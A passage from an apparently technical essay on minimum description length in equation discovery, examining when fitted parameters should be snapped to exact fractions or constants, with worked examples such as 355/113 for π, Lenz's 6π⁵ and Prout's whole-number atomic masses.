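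The problem lies partly in the choice of data. GPT-J correctly answers 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. If the aim is to describe its answers instead of the true sums, a description that starts with a + b has to list the other 1,950 cases, and just marking which ones they are takes about 7,100 bits if they follow no pattern. A longer formula that predicted many of the mistakes could then give a shorter total description. MDL can therefore detect a mismatch between formula and network, but only if the researcher scores the formula against the network's outputs and includes inputs the network gets wrong. Both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their replacement experiments only on problems the model had answered correctly.

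### An exact form that training did not find

In small networks built from the right parts, one might expect snapping to reveal an exact formula whenever one exists. Germany, Abdo and Bakarji (2026), in *EML Trees Are Universal Approximators*, tried this with a function that Andrzej Odrzywołek had introduced earlier that year, EML(x, y) = eˣ − ln y. Nested copies of it, together with the number 1, can express every elementary function exactly. Germany and colleagues gave each copy six adjustable parameters:

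a·e^(bx + c) + d·ln(ey + f)

Here the e in the second term is a parameter, while the e raised to a power is Euler's number. They proved that trees of such units can represent polynomials exactly. Then they fitted trees of seven units and 42 parameters to 200 noiseless points from each of five functions. For the snapping test, they moved parameters one at a time to the nearest of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, accepted a move if the loss rose by no more than 30%, and refitted the rest.

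| Function | Parameters snapped | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ − x | 7 of 42 | 0.73% | 0.69% |
| tanh(2x) | 0 of 42 | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| sin x | 3 of 42 | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| e^(−x²) | 0 of 42 | 0.39% | 0.32% |
| sin(3x)·e^(−x²/2) | 3 of 42 | 11.8% | 7.7% |

No unit had all six parameters snap. The tree for x³ − x matches the curve by adding exponentials and logarithms with arbitrary slopes whose deviations happen to cancel. The formula x³ − x fits the data exactly and is close to the tree's output, but it would poorly describe how the tree produces that output.

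The tolerance was loose by MDL standards. If the loss was the mean squared error, a 30% rise over 200 data points adds about 38 bits to the code length of the data, whereas a fitted parameter adds only 3.8 bits plus a constant under the (k/2) log₂ N formula.

In another respect, the test was probably too strict. The parameter c is redundant, because a·e^(bx + c) equals (a·e^c)·e^(bx). One can therefore set c to 0 in each of the seven units and adjust a to compensate, which gives seven snaps that leave the function unchanged. None of these appeared for tanh(2x), which suggests that Germany and colleagues applied the tolerance before refitting, whereas the AI Physicist refits first.

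The fitted tree also had only seven units, while the known exact construction of x³ − x needs 12. Nothing in the training pushed the parameters towards whole numbers, and Germany and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that does so or starting from the exact construction. Snapping may therefore still work on these trees, but the result shows that ordinary training can fit a function closely without coming near its exact form, even with building blocks designed for exact forms.

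### Short equations and understanding

A short formula can also fail to explain the physical system. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) reviews how researchers who discover equations from data use the word "interpretable". Most never define it, and they usually mean sparse, or having few terms. A popular method, SINDy, picks a few terms from a library of candidates to describe how a system changes over time. In one application, researchers used a neural network to compress a system into a few abstract variables, then called the sparse equations for those variables interpretable without indicating how to interpret the variables.

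Rowan and Doostan want "interpretable" to mean that a scientist understands the mechanism. On this view sparsity is often unnecessary, because a long equation is interpretable if each term has a known physical meaning. Sparsity is also not enough, because a short formula may have no known mechanism behind it. The cube in the Friedmann equation reflects a mechanism, since the density of matter falls in inverse proportion to volume as the universe expands, but the shorter θ₀x^x reflects no known mechanism.

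Under this standard, understanding an equation means connecting it to mechanisms that scientists already know. Rowan and Doostan accept that a program may then be unable to discover anything both new and interpretable where prior knowledge is lacking. Equation-discovery researchers often compare their work to Johannes Kepler's, which suggests a weaker standard. Kepler published his laws of planetary motion decades before Isaac Newton derived them from gravity, and their simple form was useful before anyone could explain it. A short formula may likewise be useful as a clue, as long as researchers don't mistake it for an explanation.

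### Why a network's simplicity is not brevity

A network that fits data from a simple law may not have found that law, even if networks are biased towards simple solutions. A defender of snapping might argue that this bias makes finding the law likely, but *Programs as Singularities* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It studies a learner that infers a program from examples, where the machine running the program may misread its symbols. The probabilities of misreading are the parameters, so each exact program is a point in a continuous space, as a trained network is.

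If the machine misreads a symbol with a small probability ε, and one misreading makes the output wrong, then the chance of a wrong output is proportional to ε and the squared error in the predicted probabilities is proportional to ε². With N data points, squared errors below about 1/N are undetectable, so ε can be anything up to about 1/√N. Stating ε to that precision takes ½ log₂ N bits, the usual description length for a fitted parameter.

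Now suppose the program reads the symbol three times and uses the majority reading. The output is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong, so the chance of error is proportional to ε² and the squared error to ε⁴. Any ε up to about N^(−1/4) is now consistent with the data, and the symbol needs only ¼ log₂ N bits.

As a result, a longer program can need fewer bits than a shorter one. If a program has 100 symbols that each need ½ log₂ N bits, the total is 50 log₂ N. Suppose 20 more symbols make it run three times and take a vote. The original 100 symbols then need 25 log₂ N bits and the new ones at most 10 log₂ N, for a total of at most 35 log₂ N. The 120-symbol program is simpler by this measure because more of the nearby settings give the right answers.

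Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this kind of simplicity into a description length. They proved that, if some setting of the network reproduces the true distribution exactly, a two-part code can come within

λ log N − (m − 1) log log N + a constant

of the ideal length. The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as one demands more accuracy, and m is a whole number that describes the shape of that region. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, which gives back the familiar (k/2) log N. In a network it can be much smaller.

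Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ at many points during the training of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with a larger λ were generally harder to compress, and for rounding the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

So MDL does apply to networks, but the network's design determines the code. A solution that tolerates imprecise weights is short in that code, though it may look long and redundant as a symbolic formula. The theory describes a Bayesian learner that weighs all possible parameter settings, and researchers do not yet understand how closely gradient descent follows it. The argument therefore removes a reason to expect the short formula inside the network, but it does not prove that the formula is absent.

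### Counting bits inside the network

The best reply to the objection is to keep the minimum description length criterion but apply it to the network's internal activity or weights rather than to the data.

Many interpretability researchers describe a network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each internal state from a few of them. The standard objective adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that this objective favours ever larger dictionaries, because a more specialised feature can replace several general ones. They propose choosing the autoencoder that gives the shortest message, counting the bits needed to identify the active features and to encode their strengths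 and the remaining error.

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, so that naming one takes about 10 bits, and recording its strength takes 6 more. A state with ten active features then needs 160 bits. A dictionary of a million features might describe the same state with only eight, but naming each one takes about 20 bits, so the sparser description is longer, at 208 bits. When Ayonrinde and colleagues applied their criterion to images of handwritten digits, it favoured features that represent line segments over those that represent whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

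The remaining error is still measured in the internal state, where a small error can remove something the network depends on, as the bracket experiments showed. A dictionary also describes what the network represents but not how it uses those representations.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), works on the weights instead. It splits them into components, each the same shape as the full set of weights, and minimises three quantities together:

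- the difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components
- the change in output when only the few components most relevant to an input are active
- the complexity of each component, measured by how many independent directions its weight matrices use

Braun and colleagues aim for a minimal description of the network's mechanisms. Because the components must add up to the original weights, the full decomposition gives the same outputs as the network, even on new inputs. But the claim that only certain components matter for a given input can still fail on inputs unlike those used in the fitting. The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, even where several features shared the same neurons or a mechanism was spread over several layers. However, it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

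A successor by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), uses simpler components and learns to predict how much each one matters for each input, from 0 to 1. During training it multiplies each component by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A component with importance 0 can therefore be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1 without changing the output. The method handled somewhat larger networks than its predecessor and recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately.

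These methods address the objection that description length ignores the network, but they lose most of what made snapping attractive. They output features or weight matrices full of decimals. To get an exact law from these, someone still has to work out what each component computes and whether its numbers are really integers.

### Tests on new inputs

The easiest way to check a formula is to run it alongside the network on inputs unlike those used to find it. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) in effect did this for a + b in *AI-rithmetic*, by asking language models to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell substantially as the numbers grew for every model except one that could run code.

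Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In one, the model shifted one number by a few places before adding. In the other, it carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Together, these account for 87.9% of the mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. GPT-5, which processes digits in groups of three, also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, a pattern the formula a + b doesn't predict.

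Some of these failures follow a short formula. Bie and colleagues found that the carrying errors look largely independent, so a problem with n borderline columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of an error in each borderline column. About 19 columns in 100 are borderline when the digits are random. If p is 1%, the model should avoid carrying errors in about 83% of sums of 100-digit numbers. A formula like this could describe the network itself, rather than the task that a + b describes.

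A formula that predicts errors well for some networks may fail for others. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that one short formula predicts how accuracy falls with length for two models, Flash and DeepSeek, but fails completely for Gemini Pro. It proposes that this is because Gemini Pro switches between algorithms depending on the length of the numbers. When the prompt forced all three models to follow the same digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted all of them.

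### Tests by intervention

Even if a formula matches a network's outputs on every input, the network may compute them differently. To find out, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. If the network represents the sum as a single quantity, replacing that quantity with the one from another problem should make the network give the other problem's answer.

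Juan and colleagues ran this test on Gemma4-12B-it. They searched a 3,840-dimensional internal state for 22 directions along which swapping the values between two problems would swap the answers. With the values swapped, the model produced the other problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on whether the problem was addition or subtraction and whether it was given as text or an image.

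They also found a step that does not appear in any formula for the sum. The model writes its answer one digit at a time, and 13 of the 22 directions have almost no influence on the digit it is about to write. When two answers shared their first digit, swapping the values along these 13 directions left that digit unchanged but changed the next one to match the other answer in 77.6% of cases. The model apparently computes the whole answer early and stores part of it for later digits.

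A successful intervention is much better evidence than a failed one, because a failure may only mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for carries in one family of models. The search found no intervention that reliably controlled them, though the paper cautions that one may still exist. Bie and colleagues saw wrong carries in other models' answers, which fits a model doing schoolbook addition with occasional slips. That description is short and predicts many of the errors, but the answers alone can't confirm that the model follows those steps internally.

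## Is a parameter near a simple fraction really that fraction?

A researcher who wants the law behind the data may have to decide whether a parameter that training leaves at 1.4999917 has a true value of 3/2. Wu and Tegmark take its closeness to 3/2 as a hint that it does. A statistician would first ask how often an arbitrary number falls that close to such a simple fraction, which can be calculated from the number of bits Wu and Tegmark assign to fractions.

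### How often an arbitrary number matches

A positive fraction m/n takes log₂[(1 + m)n] bits to encode. Near a value r, m is about rn, so B bits allow denominators up to about √(2^B/r). An interval of length one contains about 0.3Q² different fractions with denominators up to Q, so about 0.3 × 2^B/r of them take at most B bits, and each extra bit doubles that number.

| Budget in bits | Fractions from 1 up to 2 | Chance that an arbitrary number in this range is within 0.00001 of one |
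|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.012% |
| 10 | 210 | 0.42% |
| 15 | about 6,900 | about 14% |

If a number matches a fraction when it lies within δ of it, each fraction covers an interval of length 2δ. As long as these intervals don't overlap, the chance that an arbitrary number near r matches some fraction of at most B bits is about 0.6 × δ × 2^B/r. The parameter 1.4999917 is 0.0000083 from 3/2, which takes 3 bits. Fewer than one in 30,000 arbitrary numbers near 3/2 would be that close to a fraction of at most 3 bits.

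Stating r to a precision of δ takes log₂(r/δ) bits, so using a fraction that takes B bits instead saves s = log₂(r/δ) − B bits. Substituting this into the formula gives a chance of about 0.6 × 2^−s. The bits saved therefore measure how surprising the match is. A match that saves ten bits has a chance of about one in 1,700.

### Correcting for many tries

That figure is for one parameter and a tolerance fixed in advance. The AI Physicist tries several candidates for each parameter, from simple but rough approximations to complicated but close ones, and any of them could save bits by luck. If it makes T tries in total, the expected number of false matches that save at least s bits is about T × 2^−s. One should therefore subtract log₂ T from the saving before treating it as evidence.

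The ball worlds pass this test comfortably. They have 105 regions with ten numbers each, so five candidates per number would make 5,250 tries, a correction of about 12 bits. The coefficients were accurate to about 10^−7, and at that precision replacing a decimal with 1/3 saves 19 bits. Subtracting the correction leaves 7 bits, which means the chance of even one equally good false match among all the tries is about 1%.

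The remaining bits are more convincing in fields where exact values are common. *A Cautionary Example Relating to the Interpretation of Numerical Results* (2021) points out that teachers often design homework problems to have integer answers. Students learn to read a near-integer on a calculator as an integer, and the habit misleads them on real problems. Suppose a parameter that isn't a simple fraction has a 1 in 50 chance of matching one closely. If half the parameters in a field are simple fractions, 50 out of 51 such matches are right. If only one parameter in a thousand is, about 95% of the matches are false. Much of the disagreement between physicists who snap parameters and statisticians who object is about this proportion, which nobody has measured for undiscovered laws.

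### A false fraction for π

Suppose the true law is y = πx and the precision floor ε is 2^−22, or about 0.00000024, which is realistic because it is the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers around π. Writing π as a decimal takes 23.7 bits. The fraction 355/113 takes 15.3 bits and differs from π by 0.00000027, an error that adds only 0.6 bits. A screen that scores only the parameter therefore favours the false fraction by 7.8 bits.

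This match is only moderately lucky. A single candidate has roughly a one in 220 chance of saving 7.8 bits. Four of π's continued-fraction candidates (3, 22/7, 333/106 and 355/113) take fewer bits than the decimal, which raises the chance to about one in 55. In a network with 100 arbitrary parameters, we would expect about two matches this good.

The AI Physicist would still count the bits needed to describe the data before switching to the fraction. If the predictions were otherwise perfect and x were about 1, switching to 355/113 would add 0.6 bits per data point. With fifteen data points, the added bits would outweigh the 8.4 bits saved on the parameter, so the program would keep the decimal.

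Real measurements also have errors, which hide the shift. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, moving every prediction by Δ adds Δ²/(2σ² ln 2) bits per point on average. The extra data bits exceed 8.4 only when there are more than about 11.6 (σ/Δ)² points.

| Measurement error σ | Points needed to reject 355/113 |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | about 160 |
| 0.00001 | about 16,000 |
| 0.001 | about 160 million |

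In every row, the data determine the parameter to within about 0.00000008, less than a third of the gap between π and 355/113. With fewer points, the wrong number, 355/113, gives the shorter description. No refinement of the code lengths assigned to fractions would help, because the evidence against 355/113 isn't in the data.

*The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) gives a general version of this calculation. The evidence that distinguishes two candidate equations grows with the average squared difference between their predictions, times the number of independent samples, divided by the error variance. Readings of a moving system taken in quick succession are nearly identical and so not independent. Recording a ball's position a thousand times more often therefore does not give a thousand times the evidence.

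### Constants that the code cannot name

When the data rule out 355/113, the program keeps 3.1415927 as a decimal and does not identify it as π. This is because its code has no short description for π, as was also true of √2.

The obvious remedy is a longer list of constants. In *Vitrify Exact Learning*, Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026) describe a program from their company, Vitrify Labs. It takes numerical values of a function, looks for a differential equation that the function satisfies, and then tries to make the equation's coefficients exact. It scores a fraction by the number of digits by which it beats chance, which is the saving in bits converted to decimal digits. At the floor used above, 355/113 scores only about 2 as a match for π. If no fraction scores well enough, the program looks for combinations of π, e, log 2, √π and other constants.

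One of their examples is the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The program found a coefficient of 9.8696044010893586… from 40-digit values and identified it as π². Its first estimate of the same coefficient from an ordinary table of double-precision numbers was 9.8693 ± 0.0021. The simplest fraction in that range is 227/23, which takes 12.4 bits, while the decimal takes 12.2, so there is no reason to snap at that precision. The program recognised π² only after re-estimating the coefficient with candidate solutions of the equation.

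A longer list also produces more false matches, for the same reason that a larger bit budget does. A match that is far too good for chance can still be inexact. *A Cautionary Example Relating to the Interpretation of Numerical Results* mentions the number e^(π√163), which Charles Hermite recognised in 1859 as an integer to 12 decimal places. Someone who knew only those 12 places would save about 40 bits by rounding it, and the odds against such a match by chance are a trillion to one. But the number is actually 640,320³ + 744 minus about 7.5 × 10^−13, a near miss that number theorists can explain. A large saving rules out coincidence, but the number may be close to the integer for a real reason without being equal to it.

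### The proton and the electron

In 1951 Friedrich Lenz published a two-sentence letter in *Physical Review*. He gave the latest measurement of the proton-to-electron mass ratio, 1836.12 ± 0.05, and observed that 6π⁵ is also 1836.12. In *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016) reprint the letter and ask how surprised a reader should have been.

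One study counted how many numbers of a given length match a simple expression in every digit. It used every expression that combines three constants with two operations. The constants were the whole numbers from 1 to 9, π, e, Euler's constant and two forms of the golden ratio, and the operations were addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, roots and logarithms. This gives 14³ × 7² = 134,456 expressions, many with the same value. All two-digit numbers match at least one expression, as do about 86% of three-digit numbers, but only 1.2% of five-digit numbers such as 1836.1 do.

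So Lenz's match is mildly surprising if he looked at only one constant. A physicist who compared 60 five-digit constants with the same list would have about an even chance of at least one match. The choice of list matters as much as the choice of operators does in symbolic regression. When Amir and colleagues added constants named after mathematicians to the list, the share of five-digit numbers with a match rose from 1.2% to 42%. They also typed 1836.1 into an online tool that searches a huge collection of constants. The tool did not find 6π⁵ but returned more complicated expressions, including 10,000 times the value of a Bessel function at 151/16.

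Later measurements removed the agreement. Dubé (2017), in *A reminder of the powers of π*, gives the most recent value in the table.

| Year | Measured ratio | Difference from 6π⁵ | Difference as a multiple of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 1836.12 ± 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 2015 | 1836.15267245 ± 0.00000075 | 0.035 | 46,000 |
| 2017 | 1836.15267389 ± 0.00000017 | 0.035 | 203,000 |

The formula is still accurate to within 0.002%, and Dubé calls it a good approximation, but it cannot be an exact law.

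Even in 1951, counting bits would have favored keeping the decimal over snapping to 6π⁵, because picking one of 134,456 expressions takes 17 bits and stating 1836.12 to within 0.05 takes 15. By 2017 the decimal took 33 bits, so a correct formula would have saved 16. But 6π⁵ differs from the measured value, and stating the difference takes another 18 bits, so the formula plus this correction is slightly longer than the decimal. The 1951 result depends on the code, though. A code with shorter codewords for products and whole-number powers, which are common in physics, could have brought 6π⁵ below 15 bits.

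### Who does the rounding in a benchmark

Reported rates of exact recovery depend on whether the program has to find the exact numbers itself. Gallo and colleagues test how well two programs recover the equations of simple atmospheric models. Before scoring a formula, they round any constant within 0.001 of a simple fraction to that fraction, and they do the same to the true formula. They reasonably want log(x² + 1.0000081) and log(x² + 1) to count as the same term. Without rounding, the first would count as a spurious term and the second as a missing one, and each would earn 0.05 instead of 1.

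Rounding makes little difference for ordinary coefficients, because a coefficient of 0.251 already scores 0.994 when the law has 0.25. But the tolerance is wide enough to allow chance matches. It would round 6.4% of arbitrary decimals if "simple" means a denominator of at most 10, and a quarter of them if the limit is 20.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which language models write formulas and run experiments on them. The paper calls a formula exact if adjusting its constants can make it equal the true one. Whole-number exponents must already be right, but all other constants can be adjusted. The checking script also rounds a constant to a nearby integer or simple fraction if this barely changes the output. In one problem, the true law contains the cube root of a speed, and the system's formula counts as exact with an exponent of 0.3333.

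By these rules, the system recovered six of twelve equations exactly and five more with negligible extra terms. Three of the six exact formulas have a fitted constant, printed as 1.000 or 0.3333, where the law has 1 or 1/3. The system did not snap these constants, so the three formulas would not count under the rule that Wu and Tegmark applied to the ball worlds, which would leave at most three exact recoveries. Snapping would very probably have worked, because the mean squared errors of these formulas on new data are between 10^−14 and 10^−12 of the target's variance.

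Other benchmarks define recovery differently. *ERBench* (2026) accepts a formula that differs from the true one by an overall factor or an added constant, so y = 3.027x would count as recovering y = 3x. No procedure can decide in general whether two formulas are equivalent, so it reports the formulas it can match symbolically as a lower limit and uses a numerical check for an upper limit. Irwin and colleagues count a function as recovered if it is accurate to 10^−5, both inside the range of the data and somewhat beyond it. Their program recovered 45 of 53 classic targets by this measure, but a correct form with fitted decimals also passes, so the figure doesn't show how often the program found the exact constants. *MorphingNet* (2026), which turns trained networks into formulas, requires an error below 10^−12, so constants must be right to about twelve digits, whether or not they are simple.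 It reports success in 96 of 104 cases.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to a program that returns a slightly wrong coefficient for the law y = 2x, with x between 0 and 1.

| Criterion | Is 1.9999 accepted? | Is 1.999999 accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| *ERBench* | yes | yes |
| Gallo and colleagues | yes | yes |
| Peng and colleagues | yes | yes |
| Irwin and colleagues | no | yes |
| *MorphingNet* | no | no |
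| Wu and Tegmark | no | no |

These rules suit researchers who care mainly about the form of an equation. But a recovery rate under any of the first four is no evidence that a program can distinguish 2 from 1.999999, and it is not comparable with the AI Physicist's 92.5%.

### What would settle a case

The most direct test is to determine the parameter more precisely. If the fraction is right, each further correct digit saves another 3.3 bits, whereas the saving from a wrong fraction stops growing once the measurement can resolve the difference. Irwin and colleagues' program applies this test to functions that it can evaluate to any number of digits. With the snapped coefficients, the equation for the Fresnel integral held to within about 10^−32 at 40 digits of precision and about 10^−72 at 80 digits, so the discrepancy shrank in step with the rounding error. If a coefficient had been only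 nearly correct, the discrepancy would have stopped shrinking much earlier.

Physicists can't measure a parameter to 40 more digits, but they can often collect fresh data. If they choose the fraction before looking at the new data, they test only one candidate and don't need to correct for multiple tries. The new data should also come from different conditions, because a wrong formula can still predict held-out data well. Gallo and colleagues gave one of their programs a library with none of the true terms in it, and on two of five trajectories from a gently oscillating system, it still predicted the held-out data almost perfectly.

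The clearest example is the exponent in the law of gravity. On a perfectly circular orbit the distance never changes, so an inverse-square force and a spring that pulls harder with distance can produce identical motion. Any exponent would fit, and snapping it to 2 would be a guess. If the distance varies by 1%, an exponent of 1.9999 instead of 2 changes the ratio between the forces at the nearest and farthest points by only about one part in a million. On a more elongated orbit, much cruder measurements could detect the same difference in the exponent.

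When a number isn't known precisely enough to settle the question, an independent reason for its value can. The power that a hot black body radiates depends on its temperature and three constants of nature, multiplied by a factor of 40.802624638. Amir and colleagues note that this factor matches 2π⁵/15 to seven figures, and Max Planck's theory of radiation gives exactly that value. Lenz had no such derivation for 6π⁵. A search over the list of 134,456 short expressions would have wrongly favoured 6π⁵ over 2π⁵/15, because 2π⁵/15 needs four constants, one more than the list allows.

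## How large must a real effect be to survive the penalty?

When data are noisy, the total description can be shorter with 355/113 than with π, and for the same reason it can be shorter with a law that omits air resistance than with the true law that includes it. If drag changes a coefficient in a ball's law of motion from 2 to 1.9998, snapping the coefficient to 2 removes the drag. MDL accepts this whenever it shortens the total description, so we can calculate how large an effect must be for MDL to keep it.

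### The survival threshold

Take the simplest case, a parameter that shifts every prediction by the same amount. There are N measurements with normal noise of standard deviation σ, so the fitted value has a standard error of σ/√N. Moving the parameter by δ from its fitted value to a nearby integer adds

Nδ²/(2σ² ln 2)

data bits. The AI Physicist's rule for error bits gives nearly the same figure on average, provided the noise is normal and well above the precision floor, and δ is small compared with the noise.

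The integer saves about ½ log₂ N model bits, the price of a fitted decimal apart from a constant. The two sides balance when

δ = (σ/√N) × √(ln N),

so MDL deletes any deviation smaller than about √(ln N) standard errors.

| Points | Model bits saved | Threshold in standard errors | Threshold as a fraction of σ | Fraction of σ if the saving is always 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
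| 10,000 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 0.030 | 0.067 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

The last column uses Wu and Tegmark's usual floor of ε = 2^−32, at which a decimal close to 1 takes 32 bits however many data points there are. Snapping the decimal saves nearly all of those bits, so the threshold rises to about 6.7 standard errors, above the five at which particle physicists customarily announce a discovery. A program with this floor would delete an effect of six standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 500 million tries. This hardly mattered in the ball worlds, which had no measurement noise and tiny standard errors.

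In general, a saving of B bits puts the threshold at about 1.18√B standard errors. Dropping a whole term also saves the bits that encode its symbols. Four symbols of four kinds take another 8 bits, which raises the threshold at 10,000 data points from 3.0 to 4.5 standard errors.

These thresholds apply to the fitted value, which typically differs from the true value by about one standard error. A true effect at the threshold therefore survives about half the time. To have a 98% chance of surviving, it must be two standard errors above the threshold.

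### Kinetic energy at one percent of the speed of light

When Udrescu and colleagues gave AI Feynman 2.0 data on how kinetic energy depends on mass, velocity and the speed of light, it found a Pareto frontier of four formulas. Two of them stood out as corners of the frontier, the classical mv²/2 and Einstein's

mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1).

At low speeds, Einstein's formula for kinetic energy gives a value higher than the classical one by a fraction of about ¾v²/c². For an electron accelerated by 26 volts, which moves at roughly 0.01c, the excess is 0.0075%. If each energy measurement has an error of 0.1%, leaving out relativity shifts the prediction by 0.075 standard deviations, which adds about 0.004 bits per point to the description of the data. A relativistic formula that is 20 bits longer than the classical one therefore shortens the total description only after about 4,900 points.

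| Speeds near | Excess over mv²/2 | Bits lost per point without relativity | Points needed to repay 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001c | 0.000075% | 0.0000004 | 49 million |
| 0.01c | 0.0075% | 0.004 | 4,900 |
| 0.03c | 0.068% | 0.33 | 61 |
| 0.1c | 0.76% | 41 | 1 |

Below a tenth of the speed of light, the number of measurements needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the speed, so increasing the speed tenfold helps as much as taking 10,000 times as many measurements.

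The figure of 20 bits is a round number. Under the program's own rules, mv²/2 takes 13.6 bits, and Einstein's formula in its usual form comes to about 51. Between them on the frontier is a formula that physicists don't use,

mc²(1/cos(v/c) − 1),

which comes to about 36 bits. Udrescu and colleagues point out that it agrees with the expansion of Einstein's formula in the v² term and has a v⁴ coefficient of 5/24 where the true one is 3/8. In other words, it captures five ninths of the first relativistic correction.

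For speeds near 0.01c, the classical formula has the smallest total of model bits and data bits up to about 6,800 points. The cosine formula has the smallest total from there to about 19,000 points, and Einstein's formula has the smallest beyond that. So an effect can survive the penalty but be described by the wrong formula. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 points would correctly conclude that mv²/2 is incomplete, but would replace it with the cosine formula, which is also false.

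### When noise hides the whole formula

The same calculation applies to a whole formula. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked how much noise would stop the true formula from having the shortest description. They drew two formulas from a prior based on published equations, generated between 25 and 400 points from each, and added increasing amounts of noise. They then sampled candidate formulas in proportion to their posterior probability and checked whether any had a shorter description than the true one.

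For one of the formulas, they made 40 data sets of 100 points at each noise level. At low noise, the true formula always had the shortest description. Once the noise exceeded about 0.6, in the units of the output, a wrong formula had a shorter description on some of the data sets, and above 2 this was true of nearly all of them. Above 3, most of the sampled formulas were trivial (typically a constant) or nearly so.

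Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues explain the transition as a contest between just two candidates, the true formula and a constant. For large N, the two have equal description lengths when the noise is about

√( N⟨δ²⟩ / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) ).

Here ⟨δ²⟩ is the variance of the true formula's output over the range of the data, k is its number of parameters, and Δ is the number of extra nats needed to state its form. With k = 2 and Δ = 0, this reduces to the earlier survival threshold of √(ln N) standard errors.

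Suppose the true formula has three parameters and Δ is 5 nats. With 100 points, the constant beats the true formula once the noise reaches about 2.2 times the spread of the formula's output. With 400 points, the threshold is about 4.2 times the spread. These values are upper limits because a third formula may beat the true one at a lower noise level, as the cosine formula does in the kinetic energy example. In the experiments, the observed transition was still close to the limit.

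Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that no method can learn the true formula beyond the transition. This is true for someone with only the data and the prior. A physicist whose theory already singles out the formula has, in effect, a much shorter code for it. If Δ were zero, the limit for 100 points in the example would be 3.2 instead of 2.2.

In their study, the selected formula predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed, both well below the transition and well above it. This is because the program had the right formula at low noise, and high noise swamped the difference between formulas. Predictions were noticeably worse than necessary only around the transition, where the program sometimes had the right formula and sometimes didn't. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, who also worked on this study, tested their program on points drawn from the line y = −2.3 + 4.1x. At high noise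 it returned formulas that were too simple, but they call this underfitting reasonable because the formulas differed from the line by very little compared with the noise.

Dropping a term that has no visible effect in the present data is reasonable for predicting more data of the same kind. But the term can still matter to someone who wants the underlying law or will use the formula at other speeds.

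### Whole-number atomic masses

In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Many measured values were close to whole numbers, but some, such as chlorine's 35.5, were not. In 1901 the physicist Robert John Strutt estimated that the best-measured weights had at most about a one in a thousand chance of lying so close to whole numbers by accident, and he rightly rejected coincidence. The same kind of calculation can estimate how often an arbitrary decimal falls near a simple fraction.

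Francis Aston explained the exceptions from 1919 with his mass spectrograph, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. Chlorine is a mixture of atoms with masses close to 35 and 37. With oxygen set to 16, nearly all the masses he measured were whole numbers to within about one part in a thousand, but hydrogen's was 1.008. In Prout's units, where hydrogen is 1, helium therefore has a mass of 3.97 instead of 4.

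Snapping the ratio of helium's mass to hydrogen's from 3.97 to 4 would capture the fact that a helium nucleus consists of four particles of nearly equal mass. It would also erase the 0.7% difference, which is the mass equivalent of the energy released when hydrogen turns into helium. Arthur Eddington argued in 1920 that this energy could keep the stars shining.

Whether MDL would have led to this mistake depends on the precision of the measurement. With a precision of 1%, snapping to 4 adds only about 0.4 data bits and saves about 4 model bits, so the deviation disappears. With a precision of 0.1%, the deviation is about seven standard errors, and snapping adds about 37 data bits but saves only 8 model bits, so the decimal is kept. It would have been kept even with a floor of 2^−32, but only by about 5 bits.

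Choosing either 4 or 3.97 loses information. Aston later recorded both the whole number and the remaining difference. He divided the difference by the whole number and called the result the packing fraction. The packing fractions of many elements lie near a smooth curve, which is a short description of them. A program can likewise keep the remainders after snapping and look for a formula that fits them.

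### Finding the true model or predicting well

A lower threshold would keep more real effects but also more false ones. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard rule for choosing between models, adds a penalty of one nat per parameter regardless of N. It keeps any parameter more than 1.4 standard errors from its simple value. If the simple value is exactly right, AIC still keeps the decimal 16% of the time, and more data do not reduce that figure. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ½ ln N nats per parameter, which gives the threshold derived above.

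For a single parameter and a known noise level, the last column of the table compares the estimate's average squared error at the least favourable true value with the error from always keeping the decimal.

| Rule | Points | Chance of keeping a decimal when the simple value is right | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
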